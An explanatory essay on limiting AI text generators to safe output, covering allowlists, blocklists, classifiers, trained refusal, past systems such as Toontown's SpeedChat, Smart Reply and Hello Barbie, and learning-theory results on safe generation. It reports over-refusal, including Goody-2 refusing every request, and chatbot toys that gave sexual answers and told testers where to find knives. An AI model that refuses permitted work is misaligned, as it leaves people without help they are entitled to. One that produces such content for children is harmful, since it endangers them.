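# Restricting AI Text Generators to Safe Sentences: What It Would Prevent and What It Would Cost Literature, Art and Science

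## What would it mean to restrict a text generator to safe sentences?

A text generator is a computer program that writes in reply to whatever a person types. Nearly all of those in use today are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that run them limit what they will write, mainly to prevent people from using them to hurt others. These limits also remove some text that is harmless and some that is worth having.

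In an extreme case, a company could write a list of sentences, have people carefully check each one, and build a text generator that can output only those sentences. Such a list is called an allowlist. Unless the reviewers made a mistake, the generator would never give instructions for making a weapon. It also would not write a novel or discuss an experiment published after the list was finished.

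In Gene Wolfe's *The Book of the New Sun*, the Ascians speak only in whole sentences quoted from propaganda texts, yet one of them still manages to tell a story. *Constrained Text Generation with AI*, by the blogger Boris the Brave, applies a similar restriction to GPT-2, an early language model, by allowing it only five replies: "My name is Bob.", "My name is Alice.", "Yes", "No" and "13". When asked how many quarts make a gallon, the model ranked "13" highest, though the answer is four. When asked whether Everest is a mountain, it ranked "No" slightly above "Yes". The restriction prevents offensive wording, but an approved sentence can still be false or harmful, depending on the question. "Yes" could be a dangerous reply to someone asking whether to stop taking their heart medicine. Boris the Brave acknowledges that innocuous phrases can take on new meanings in the right context, so even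 this system is only almost perfectly safe.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, snippets of text at most a word long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as a loop that runs until the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

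$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Text generators have vocabularies of about ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more readable ones than anyone could list.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that people train models, instead of having a program draw passages from stored text, because a distribution covering only that text gives anything new a probability of zero. The remark is about training data, but it also applies to an allowlist. A machine limited to approved sentences cannot make a new sentence, but it can put the approved ones in new orders. Ten thousand sentences make 10^40 different texts of ten sentences each,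 which is plenty for an Ascian's story. No reviewer has read those texts, so nobody has checked what the sentences mean together.

### From a fixed list to a trained refusal

Providers can restrict a generator in ways much looser than a fixed list. The table runs from the strictest to the loosest.

| Form | What the system checks | When | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of sentences | Whether the text so far begins an approved sentence | Before each token | An approved sentence, apt or not |
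| Restricted vocabulary | Whether the next word is on a list of approved words | Before each token | New sentences, sometimes in roundabout wording |
| Blocklist | Whether a word is on a list of forbidden words | Before each token, or after each word or the whole text | Text that steers around the word, or a notice |
| Output classifier | A separate model's estimate of whether the text breaks a rule | As the text appears, or just before delivery | An error message, or a reply that stops partway |
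| Trained refusal | Nothing separate: training has altered the model's own probabilities | In training, with effect on every later reply | A sentence declining, or a partial answer |

To enforce a fixed list, the blogger's program looked up the approved phrases that start with the text so far and blocked every token that would not continue one of them, repeating this at each step. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly less restrictive version, in which the approved items are templates with blanks, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people on a certain date. Reviewers can check every template. If requests must also come from a list, and each request always gets the same reply, the company can replace the model with a lookup table, though Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this would be far less useful than a language model.

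Approving words instead of sentences lets the generator write something new again, but it also brings back most of the danger. A thousand approved words make 10^30 strings of ten words, so nobody can read them all in advance. A blackmailer in a thriller might say, "I know which train your sister takes home." Every word of that line belongs in a beginner's English course, but the line would be a threat if a stranger sent it to a real person.

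A blocklist reverses the rule by listing what the system may not output and allowing everything else. The blackmailer's line passes again, since it contains no violent word. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured how well such lists work by having two models play Taboo, the parlour game of describing a word without using certain obvious others, with 194 Italian cards. To mask the forbidden words, they worked out the stems before the model wrote anything and set the probability of every matching token to zero. Google's small Gemma 3 model obeyed the rules on 34.0% of cards when it had no information about the forbidden words, on 91.2% when the prompt listed them, and on 98.5% when the tokens were masked. In almost all the remaining failures under masking, the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which was not on the list.

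The mask also removed harmless words that shared a root with a forbidden one. A gentler version waited for a complete word, backed up if its stem matched, and achieved 96.4% compliance. Descriptions written this way were, if anything, easier to guess than those written under a prompted ban. A second copy of Gemma included the start of the right word in its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of them, compared with 11.3%. That difference is only eleven cards, too few to support a firm conclusion. Players of Taboo succeed by getting an idea across without its usual words, and people who rely on a blocklist for safety need to prevent this.

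An output classifier addresses meaning more directly. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, explain that developers train it on examples labelled by people, then run it on the finished reply before the user sees anything. A similar filter can screen the request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes classifiers of both kinds, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A user whose message they block gets an error, and can rephrase, complain to the company or carry on with an older model. For software built on Claude, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the classifier can cut a reply off while it is still arriving. The developer's program then receives the stop reason "refusal" with a category such as "cyber", and must remove or rewrite the refused turn, or clear the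 conversation, before going on.

A refusal, in the strict sense, is a reply in which the model declines a request because it was trained to, and it reaches the user as ordinary prose. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has them follow instructions except in specific categories (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's earlier training taught models either to comply in full or to apologise and stop. With GPT-5, the company began to score the reply instead of the request. A reply that breaks policy loses points, with a larger penalty for a worse breach, and a safe reply earns points for being helpful, so a partial answer can score higher than a refusal.

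Unlike a mask, this kind of training makes forbidden text rare rather than impossible. Aboulalaâ gives the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. It divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so the result is never exactly zero. Ji and colleagues found that no technique then available could guarantee a model would never produce undesirable text, and noted that developers often use several together.

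### The permissible set

Glukhov and colleagues offer a definition that fits the lists and the classifier exactly, and trained refusal loosely. Of all the strings that the tokens can form, the permissible set *P* contains those that the provider's rules allow, however the rules are written. The restriction is a function *f* applied to a string *x*. If *x* belongs to *P*, *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the user reads the string unchanged. If it does not, *f*(*x*) = *x*′, a substitute from *P* such as "I am unable to answer". Suppose *x* is the blackmailer's line. Under an allowlist that happens to lack the line, *x* is outside *P*, so the user reads "I am unable to answer". Under a blocklist of violent words, *x* is in *P*, so the user reads the line unchanged.

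The smallest arguably useful *P* contains only refusals. In 2024 Slashdot carried a report on Goody-2, a satirical chatbot built to take the industry's approach to safety to its extreme. Its co-creator, the artist Mike Lacher, described it as a language model "with absolutely zero risk". OpenAI says seriously that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything."

Rules for membership in *P* can concern form or meaning. "Contains no slur from this list" is a rule of form, and a program can check it exactly. "Gives no instructions for illegal acts" is a rule of meaning. Checking it requires judgment, and Glukhov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can make that judgment correctly in every case.

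Even without the proofs, the blackmailer's line shows a difficulty, because the function *f* receives only a string, and the string is identical whether a novelist or a stalker asked for it. American courts look beyond the words to decide what counts as a threat. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met. Some of them, such as "Good morning sweetheart", were ordinary except that they came from a stranger. The Court held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, and a remark about killing someone for showing up late is normally a joke. A provider can feed its classifier the whole conversation as well as the reply, which helps, but the user writes half of that conversation and can lie in it, and the eventual recipient does not appear in it.

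### Four ways to go wrong

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a threatening line that a novelist wants for a chapter, and a false negative when it allows the same line for someone who sends it to a former colleague. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks, and even a small rate can still block many people. If a hundred out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches all hundred but has a false positive rate of 1% will also block about ten thousand harmless requests, or a hundred for every harmful one.

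Over-refusal is the broader term for declining or blocking a harmless request, whether a filter or the model itself does it. If a teacher asks for a classroom poster about cleaning products that people should never mix, and the model refuses because the request mentions toxic gas, that is over-refusal even if no filter was running.

A chilling effect deters people from making a request at all, so there is no blocked request to record. The idea comes from free-speech law. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that prohibitions on speech can "chill, or deter, speech outside their boundaries". Speakers may be unsure whether a statement is prohibited, fear that the legal system will misjudge it, or worry about legal costs. Because of this danger, the Court required proof that a defendant had at least recklessly disregarded how threatening the messages would seem, though it admitted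 that this makes some dangerous people harder to prosecute.

For chatbot users, the corresponding fears would be of vague rules, a clumsy filter and a suspended account. A novelist who has heard of such suspensions and drops the blackmailer from the book without ever typing the line has felt a chilling effect. This stretches the term a little, since the legal doctrine concerns governments and most filters belong to companies. The term was already imprecise in law. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the Supreme Court has never set a test for when a claim of chilled speech is enough to show a violation, and has accepted some claims while dismissing others much like them.

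### What is lost, for which harms, and who decides

*A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023) argues that restricting a generator to safe outputs makes creativity harder. It defines a creative work as one that is both good and new, and treats safety as one more constraint, which shrinks the range of achievable combinations of quality and novelty. The paper argues from definitions and takes no measurements, so it does not show whether the loss is large or trivial. Varshney and Varshney expect the loss to matter little in practice, because jobs that need safety, such as writing boilerplate, tend not to be the ones that need creativity, such as inspiring a poet. But a general-purpose chatbot writes both boilerplate and thrillers under the same rules, so the loss may show up in its breadth, meaning how much of the range of acceptable text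 it produces.

How much a restriction's losses matter depends on the harm it prevents. Ji and colleagues sort the harms that motivate developers into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and deliberate misuse. Some of these are much easier to document than others. Researchers can find and interview a person who acted on false medical advice, for example. When Ji and colleagues wrote, the worst case in public discussion was a language model teaching someone to build a bomb or a bioweapon, and they called for research into how much risk that added beyond what people could already find through Google. Whether a harm justifies a restriction depends on this kind of evidence and on how bad the harm would be.

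Someone has to choose *P*. In the definition of Glukhov and colleagues it is the model provider, as it is in practice for most chatbots. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's rules as a public framework, so outsiders can at least read them and object. Comparing models is another way to find out what a provider restricts. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1, calls a restriction "global" when R1 and other companies' models all refuse a topic, and "local" when R1 alone refuses. Its local cases include politically sensitive questions that the other models answered with facts. A provider can use the same function *f* to withhold weapon instructions or an episode of its own country's history, and a user who reads "I am unable to answer" cannot tell from those words which kind of rule produced them.

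## What happened when systems were limited to approved words or sentences?

Companies restricted people to approved words and sentences long before chatbots existed. In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world for children tied to its film *Hercules*, and consulted Electric Communities, a firm whose founders had built two early social virtual worlds. One of them, Randy Farmer, later described the discussions in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). Farmer asked how to tell whether a message would be a problem. Disney answered that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed." A company with that standard cannot rely on complaints, since a child who misses an insult will not report it. Electric Communities replied that chat could not meet the standard without exorbitant moderation costs and would have to be dropped.

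### Harmless words, rude sentences

Someone from Disney then suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager had seen this fail at KA-Worlds, an earlier project to link sick children in different hospitals. The KA-Worlds team had spent several weeks building drop-down menus that contained only basic grammar and safe nouns, such as cars and animals. They thought it was the perfect solution until they tried it on a 14-year-old boy. Within minutes he had built an obscene proposition involving a long-necked giraffe and a fluffy white bunny, and KA-Worlds abandoned the approach.

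Farmer heard this second-hand and published it about a decade later, but there is plenty of newer evidence of the same problem. In the fantasy game Elden Ring, players leave messages on the ground for strangers to find. Defector's *'Elden Ring' Makes Everyone A Poet And A Reader* reports that they have 372 words, 20 sentence templates and 10 conjunctions for joining two templates. If each template takes one word, players can write 7,440 short messages (20 × 372) and about 550 million joined ones (10 × 7,440²). They use them to warn each other of enemies and to make dirty jokes, the best known of which is "try fingers, but hole". Reyes found in *Try fingers, but hole* that players gave approval to pranks and jokes more often than to good advice.

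Elden Ring's word list allows innuendo, but it also blocks useful messages. Defector's writer had worked out how to beat some insects that fire homing projectiles by sneaking up and staggering them with a charged heavy attack. The nearest available messages were "try stealth" and "be wary of ranged attack". The writer enjoys this vagueness and compares it to poetry. Poets do choose strict limits for themselves, but the vagueness is not much help to a player facing the insects.

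### Whole sentences for children

A few years after HercWorld came to nothing, Disney hired Farmer's company to build a small online world for viewers of Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens. This time the children could chat only by choosing from dozens of complete sentences written for the activities in that world. The project manager called it "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubts it was ever very popular.

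Disney tried again in 2002 with SpeedChat, the menu system in its online game Toontown. A player picked a subject, then a sentence from a submenu. The software adapted the sentences to the game, so a player who chose "I need to find …" got the names of the items their current quest required.

Mine, Shochet and Hughston (2003), in *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million*, write that Toontown's developers had feared its menus of set phrases would be too restrictive, but most users liked them. Newcomers didn't have to learn the usual gaming jargon, poor typists didn't have to spell, and in focus groups the menus helped shy players to join in. The developers were describing their own product and gave no figures, but their explanation is plausible, because the game did not need much conversation. Goslin (2004), in *Postmortem*, writes that SpeedChat, whose worst insult was "You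 stink!", let players say everything they needed to say to play the game.

Toontown also tried a blocklist for character names. Goslin's team built up a long list of bad words and euphemisms, but players kept finding ways around it, so eventually a person had to approve every name that players made up. Players who did not want to wait could use a generator, which combined approved parts into several million names such as "Dippy Funnycorn". Combining approved parts worked better here than it had at KA-Worlds, perhaps because a name has no verb.

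Even in Toontown, SpeedChat could not replace conversation. The developers added a separate, password-protected open chat for players who knew each other outside the game. Habitat Chronicles reports that users still found other ways to communicate.

Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel released in 2015, used a computer to choose its sentences, whereas in Toontown people chose them. According to *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015), the doll sent a recording of the child's speech to the servers of ToyTalk, Mattel's partner. Software there turned the speech into text, looked for keywords and selected one of 8,000 lines that writers had scripted and an actor had recorded. If the doll asked "How are you?" and the child said "fine" or "not bad", the doll replied, "Great! Me, too." The writers prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music. For answers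 they had not foreseen, they supplied a fallback such as "Really? No way!"

ToyTalk's chief executive, Oren Jacob, said in CBS News' *56 Years After Creation, Barbie Finally Finds Her Voice* that Hello Barbie's conversation would stay suitable for children however hard they tried to change that. TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids* linked to the full dialogue, more than 260 pages long, so parents could check this.

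The writers planned for difficult questions too. If a child said she was being bullied, the doll would answer that this sounded like something to discuss with a grown-up. That is sensible advice, but it is the same for every child and every kind of bullying. The fallback replies, used when the software didn't recognise what a child had said, were riskier. "Really? No way!" would be a terrible reply to a child confiding something serious, even though the sentence is harmless by itself.

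Reviewers can also approve a bad line. In 1992 Mattel sold Teen Talk Barbie, a doll with a much smaller stock of phrases, including "Math class is tough." The American Association of University Women called for a recall, and Mattel apologised and removed the line.

Many of the objections to Hello Barbie had little to do with any particular line. Engadget's *Hello Barbie has some career advice for your child* (2015) reported that privacy advocates were worried because the doll sent children's voices to a company's servers, which an approved list would not prevent. The psychologist Tracy Gleason objected to the script itself, arguing in Wellesley College's *Professor Tracy Gleason Spoke With The New York Times Magazine* that a doll with a distinct personality can no longer be whatever a child wants, and that its lines teach children which responses are appropriate in conversation. Gleason was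 making a prediction and had no measurements of children who had played with the doll.

Some toys now generate their own replies, and test results make scripted replies look better. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) covers tests of seven chatbot toys by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Two of the toys, a panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives around the house. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Hello Barbie could not have done any of this unless a writer had scripted it and Mattel had approved it. It also could not make up a new bedtime story, but that seems a reasonable limitation for a young child's toy.

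### Google's approved replies

Google used an approved list with a system much closer to a modern text generator. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a feature of the company's Inbox email app that suggested three short replies to an incoming message, which the user could choose from with one tap. The model could generate replies word by word, but Google limited it to the approved list because it had learned from real emails, which contain things a company would not want to suggest. The paper's examples include "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone".

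Kannan and colleagues considered restricting the model's vocabulary instead. They thought this might deal with swearing and misspellings, but not with the many different ways people can say something offensive. For example, a company could hardly ban any of the three words in "Leave me alone". So they decided to approve whole replies, and called the approved set *R*.

To build *R*, they removed identifying details from users' emails and collected the most frequent sentences, a few million in all. A program then reduced variants such as "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" to a common form. They defined about 100 clusters by meaning, such as thanking someone, and gave each a few example sentences. An algorithm spread the cluster labels to other sentences with similar wording and generated candidate clusters for sentences that did not fit. Finally, human raters reviewed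 the top sentences in each cluster.

The raters judged whether each reply belonged in its cluster, for example whether "Thank you." belonged under thanks. This is easier than judging whether a reply is safe to send to anyone in any situation. Google's list was therefore checked less thoroughly than the hypothetical list, whose reviewers would examine every sentence for possible harm.

When an email arrived, a small neural network first estimated whether suggestions would be useful at all. One of its jobs was to screen out open-ended questions and sensitive topics, and it let through only about 11% of messages. A second network, of an older type called an LSTM, then read the email and scored possible replies by their probability. The goal was to find

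$$r^*=\underset{r\in R}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;P(r\mid o)$$

where *o* is the original email and *r* is a possible reply. In words, *r*\* is the approved reply that the model considers most probable.

Scoring every reply in *R* would have taken too long, so Google stored them in a tree, in which replies that begin with the same words share a branch. The search built up several promising replies at once, one word at a time, and dropped any that no longer matched the beginning of a stored reply. The blogger's five-phrase version of GPT-2 used the same idea on a much smaller scale. When Google's search kept 16 partial replies at a time, it found the same best reply in 93% of cases as scoring every reply in *R*.

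A final step varied the three suggestions. The model was strongly biased towards positive replies, so if the top replies included an acceptance but no refusal, the software replaced the third with a refusal. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

Smart Reply was a success, and people used it for 10% of all replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices. However, a person read the suggestions before sending one, so an unsuitable reply usually wasted only a moment of that person's time. A chatbot that sends its approved sentences directly lacks this protection.

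Kannan and colleagues also found that short replies vary widely, even though they are among the most routine things people write. In a sample of 10 million replies of at most ten tokens, more than 40% occurred only once. A list made from frequent sentences leaves all of these out. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the share of items that occur once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So even if every reply in the sample were approved, roughly 40% or more of the next short replies would still be missing from the list.

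The figure exaggerates the problem a little, because many of the unique replies must have been ordinary messages in slightly unusual wording. Someone about to type "Yep, see you all there at 3" may be happy to send "Sure, I'll be there." In a typical day Smart Reply offered 12,900 different suggestions, which fell into 376 clusters of meaning. In a narrow setting, a list can therefore cover most of what people mean while missing much of the wording they would have used. That wording matters a great deal in a condolence letter, though hardly at all in accepting an invitation.

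### Templates and total refusal

A list of approved sentences covers more cases when the sentences have blanks to fill in. Glukhov and colleagues' email assistant uses such "prompt templates" for both the user's requests and its own summaries of incoming mail. A classifier picks the template that fits best, and the software stores the details for the blanks separately. The company can find good templates by clustering past requests, much as Google did. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method blocks many safe strings.

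Reviewers can check every template, but not what users put into it. "Help me draft an email to [Recipient] regarding [Subject]" looks innocent, but a blackmailer could enter a stranger's address and "the train your sister takes home". Toontown avoided this problem because the game filled the blanks with its own items. An email assistant has to accept names and subjects from users to be useful.

If the requests also come from a fixed list, a lookup table can supply every response. Hello Barbie was close to this, since much of its conversation was matching a keyword to a recording.

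Goody-2, a parody chatbot from 2024, sought perfect safety another way, by refusing everything. Lacher, in *GOODY-2*, boasts that it considers even "what's 2+2" dangerous and scored 0% on accuracy tests. According to a Wired report quoted in Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots*, it refused to write an essay on the American Revolution because this might glorify conflict, and to explain why the sky is blue in case someone looked straight at the sun. In Slashdot's *Pranksters Mock AI-Safety Guardrails with New Chatbot 'Goody-2'*, the business professor Ethan Mollick says the joke shows how hard it is to get guardrails right, since some are necessary but "they get intrusive fast".

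Goody-2 writes a new excuse for every question instead of choosing from a list of approved sentences, and people enjoyed it for the excuses. It answered more than half a million messages in its first two weeks. A chatbot whose only approved sentence was "I am unable to answer" would be safer still, but people would probably not send it a second message.

### Why a longer list does not help

A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word sequences. If a company approved one million of them, its list would contain one in every 10^24. That fraction understates the list's share of meaningful sentences, since nearly all of the possible sequences are gibberish.

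Smart Reply's results allow a fairer comparison. Kannan and colleagues report that their model had a perplexity of 17, which means that it had, on average, about 17 likely candidates for each next word. For a ten-word reply, that gives 17^10, or about two trillion, likely replies. This figure is rough, but it leaves out gibberish, and the million approved sentences would still be only one in two million of the total. At five seconds per sentence, one reviewer could read the approved list in about 35 working weeks, while reading all two trillion replies would take some 320,000 years without a break. Each additional word multiplies the number of replies by 17, so the company could not catch up by hiring more reviewers.

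A small list can still be useful because people use some sentences more often than others. In a children's game or a quick reply to an invitation, a few thousand sentences cover most of what people need to say, and a designer can guess nearly all of them in advance. The most important sentences in a novel or a scientific paper are usually new, so no reviewer can have approved them, and a list drawn from frequent sentences, like Google's, is especially unlikely to contain them.

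The successful systems also gave people another way to say what wasn't on the list. Toontown let friends use open chat, and Inbox users who disliked all three suggestions could type their own reply. A novelist whose chatbot is limited to approved sentences could also type the missing ones, but would then be writing the book without the chatbot's help.

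## Can the line between safe and unsafe text be drawn exactly?

A program can check exactly whether a text follows a rule about its form, such as a ban on a certain word. A rule about meaning, such as a ban on text that helps with a crime, is closer to what a company wants, but whether a text breaks it depends on who reads the text and why.

A family might send the sentence "The house will be empty until Sunday" to the neighbour who feeds their cat. Their cleaner might send it to a burglar. A novelist might give it to a character in chapter one so that readers expect a break-in. Only the cleaner's message helps a crime, but the sentence is the same in all three cases, so a rule based only on wording must allow them all or block them all.

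The sentence can also become dangerous by accident. If the family mistypes the neighbour's number, a stranger learns that the house is empty.

### When a filter must never be wrong

Glukhov and colleagues proved two theorems about the limits of filters on meaning. One concerns computer programs, which text generators write as well as prose. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of a program's behaviour, such as acting as a virus. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They add that detecting viruses is hard on real computers too, especially when the people who write them are trying to avoid detection.

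Their other theorem covers ordinary text of limited length. It assumes that a text's meaning can depend on information that the reader has and the filter lacks, and it puts no limit on what that information might be. Any string could then have a forbidden meaning for some reader, so a filter that must never let a forbidden meaning through would have to block every string. Under these assumptions, the permissible set is either empty or contains everything, and no filter on meaning can be both exact and useful.

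The argument depends on two strong assumptions, that the model follows complicated instructions perfectly and that the filter judges the output without seeing the request that produced it. The standard is also strict, because a filter that makes one mistake in a billion texts fails just like one that is wrong half the time. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat harmful output as a security problem and manage the risk by controlling who can use a model and what the model can access, instead of expecting a better classifier to remove it.

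Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models have no fast external filter that can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the models they constructed may behave in contrived ways.

### Learning the line from examples

Companies rarely have a complete definition of harm to give a filter, so they train it on examples, and it has to generalise from them. Computer scientists study this kind of learning as a game. Here, a "language" is an infinite set of strings, and the learner, an algorithm, starts with a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly chooses one of them, *K*, and reveals its strings one at a time. The strings can come in any order, but every string in *K* must eventually appear.

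E. M. Gold, who introduced the game in 1967, required the learner to work out which language *K* is, and proved that this is impossible in general. If the adversary has revealed 2, 4 and 6, *K* might be the even numbers, or all whole numbers with the odd ones still to come. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan made the task easier by requiring the learner only to produce new strings from *K*. They proved that for any list of candidates, a learner can reach a point after which it never makes another mistake. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) calls this surprising, because earlier results had suggested otherwise. Roughly, the learner favours the smallest language that fits the evidence. After 2, 4 and 6, it can output 8, which is correct for both candidates.

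*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language, *H*. The adversary now reveals strings from both languages and labels each with the one it came from. The learner must produce new strings that are in *K* but not in *H*, a set written *K* ∖ *H*. For a chatbot, *K* might be all fluent English and *H* all text that helps with a crime. The two can overlap, since instructions for a burglary can be written in fluent English, so a string the adversary has labeled *K* may later turn out to be in *H* as well. If *K* ∖ *H* is empty or finite, the learner must eventually output a special symbol meaning it has nothing safe to offer.

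### A line that keeps moving

Anastasopoulos and colleagues first asked whether a learner can work out exactly which strings are safe. Their counterexample replaces sentences with whole numbers, and *K* contains all of them, positive and negative. Zero and the positive even numbers are always harmful, and the positive odd numbers are always safe. It is uncertain which negative numbers are harmful. It could be none of them, those from −1 down to some limit, or all of them.

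The adversary begins by labelling only 0, 2, 4 and so on as harmful. Each time the learner makes the natural guess about what is safe, the adversary reveals one more harmful number.

| Harmful numbers so far | The learner's guess at the safe set | Next harmful number |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, … | 1, 3, 5, … and −1, −2, −3, … | −1 |
| 0, 2, 4, … and −1 | 1, 3, 5, … and −2, −3, −4, … | −2 |
| 0, 2, 4, … and −1, −2 | 1, 3, 5, … and −3, −4, −5, … | −3 |

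A learner that never makes the guess in the last row also fails, because the adversary can leave −3 and everything below it safe, which would make that guess right. If the learner keeps revising its guess, the adversary keeps making more negative numbers harmful. In the limit, every negative number is harmful and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. Anastasopoulos and colleagues' first theorem is that every learner fails in this way for some choice of languages.

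This does not contradict Gold's result that a learner can identify a language if it also receives examples of what lies outside it. The harmful strings are such examples, but they need not cover everything outside the safe set, and any example from *K* may later turn out to be harmful.

However, the learner could play this particular game safely by producing 1, 3, 5 and so on, without ever learning where the line is. But if only −1 and −2 are harmful, the learner gives up −3, −4 and every number below them, all of which are safe. A chatbot that avoids crime fiction because a few crime stories contain real instructions similarly gives up safe text.

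### When caution is enough

Staying well away from the line doesn't always work. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove in their second theorem that safe generation is at least as hard as Gold's original problem, so no learner can do it for every collection of languages.

The proof uses a safe generator to compare languages. Suppose the generator is given the multiples of 4 as *K* and the even numbers as *H*. Every multiple of 4 is even, so it must eventually report that nothing is safe. If the two languages are swapped, it can produce 2, 6 or 10. From these two results, a learner can tell that the multiples of 4 lie inside the even numbers. By repeating the comparison, the learner could order all the candidates that fit the evidence, placing smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them, and the first in the list would eventually be the right one. That would solve a problem that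 Gold proved unsolvable, so a safe generator that always succeeds cannot exist. Letting the generator output an arbitrary string when nothing is safe would not help, because the learner could check whether that string is in *K* and outside *H*.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues then asked what would make the task possible.

| Condition | Is safe generation always possible? |
|---|---|
| The learner could identify *K* and *H* from examples | No |
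| The learner can always tell whether one language minus another is empty | No |
| Both of the above | Yes |
| Every candidate for *K* has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for *H* | Yes |
| Only finitely many strings in *K* are harmful | Yes |

A learner that can identify both languages may still be unable to tell whether any safe sentences are left. Let *K* contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let *H* contain 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus 0 if a certain computer program eventually stops. Then 0 is safe only if the program runs forever, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

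If there are always infinitely many safe strings, the learner can assume the smallest *K* and the largest *H* that fit the evidence and use only the strings in that *K* that are not in that *H*. In the game with negative numbers, this leaves exactly the positive odd numbers. Without that guarantee, the smallest *K* minus the largest *H* might be empty even though many strings are safe, and the learner would then refuse everything, as Goody-2 does.

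Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the informal lesson for companies that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation impossible, while a narrow one can make it achievable. In their example of an easy case, the harmful language is all strings containing the word "bomb". This rule depends only on wording, and it would also block most histories of the Second World War. The positive results guarantee only that the learner will eventually stop making mistakes, with no limit on how many harmful strings it produces before then.

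### What caution costs in breadth

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, study the validity-breadth trade-off, meaning how much of a language a cautious generator has to give up. They use the ordinary game, which has no harmful language and counts any string in *K* as valid. Their theorems therefore apply to restrictions on harmful text only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because in both cases a generator that can't determine exactly where a boundary lies can avoid mistakes by keeping to a small set of clearly acceptable strings.

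One way to measure breadth is to put the strings of *K* in order, perhaps by importance, and ask what share of the first *n* the generator produces. If *O* is the set of everything it outputs, the lower density is

$$\underline{d}(O,K)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{|O\cap\{k_1,\dots,k_n\}|}{n}$$

where *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the strings of *K*. In words, it is the lowest level to which the share keeps returning as *n* grows. If *K* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, a generator that outputs the multiples of 10 has a lower density of one tenth. One that outputs only the square numbers has a lower density of zero, even though it never runs out of new ones.

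The best lower density that any generator can guarantee is one half. The generator gets one output for each string the adversary reveals and may not repeat those strings, so the adversary can claim about half of *K* first. With three outputs per turn, the limit would be three quarters. The figure of one half therefore comes from the rules of the game and does not mean that a chatbot must lose half of English. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Wei proved that one generator can achieve one half for every language on any list while eventually making no mistakes, so by this measure requiring correctness does not reduce breadth.

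But an average can hide large gaps. Consider a set that contains every positive whole number except the one after 10, the two after 100, the three after 1,000 and so on. It lacks only 15 of the first million numbers, and its lower density is 1, but its gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei call such gaps "sparse holes". In a text generator, a hole might be a topic or style that it neglects even though it covers most others well. To detect holes, Kleinberg and Wei use a stricter measure, lower Banach density, which requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region and is zero for the set described above.

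On this stricter measure, staying correct can greatly reduce the share of strings the learner gets when languages are nested inside one another. The adversary starts with strings from the smallest language, and the learner has to keep to that language in case it is *K*. Each larger language adds a layer of new strings. When the adversary moves out to the next language, it takes the first new string, and only then can the learner safely use the rest of that layer. If a region contains *m* strings from a layer, the learner can count on *m*/2 of them, rounded down. In a region of 12 strings made up of three layers of four, it can count on six, or one half. With four layers of three it can count on four, or one third, and with twelve layers of one it can count on none.

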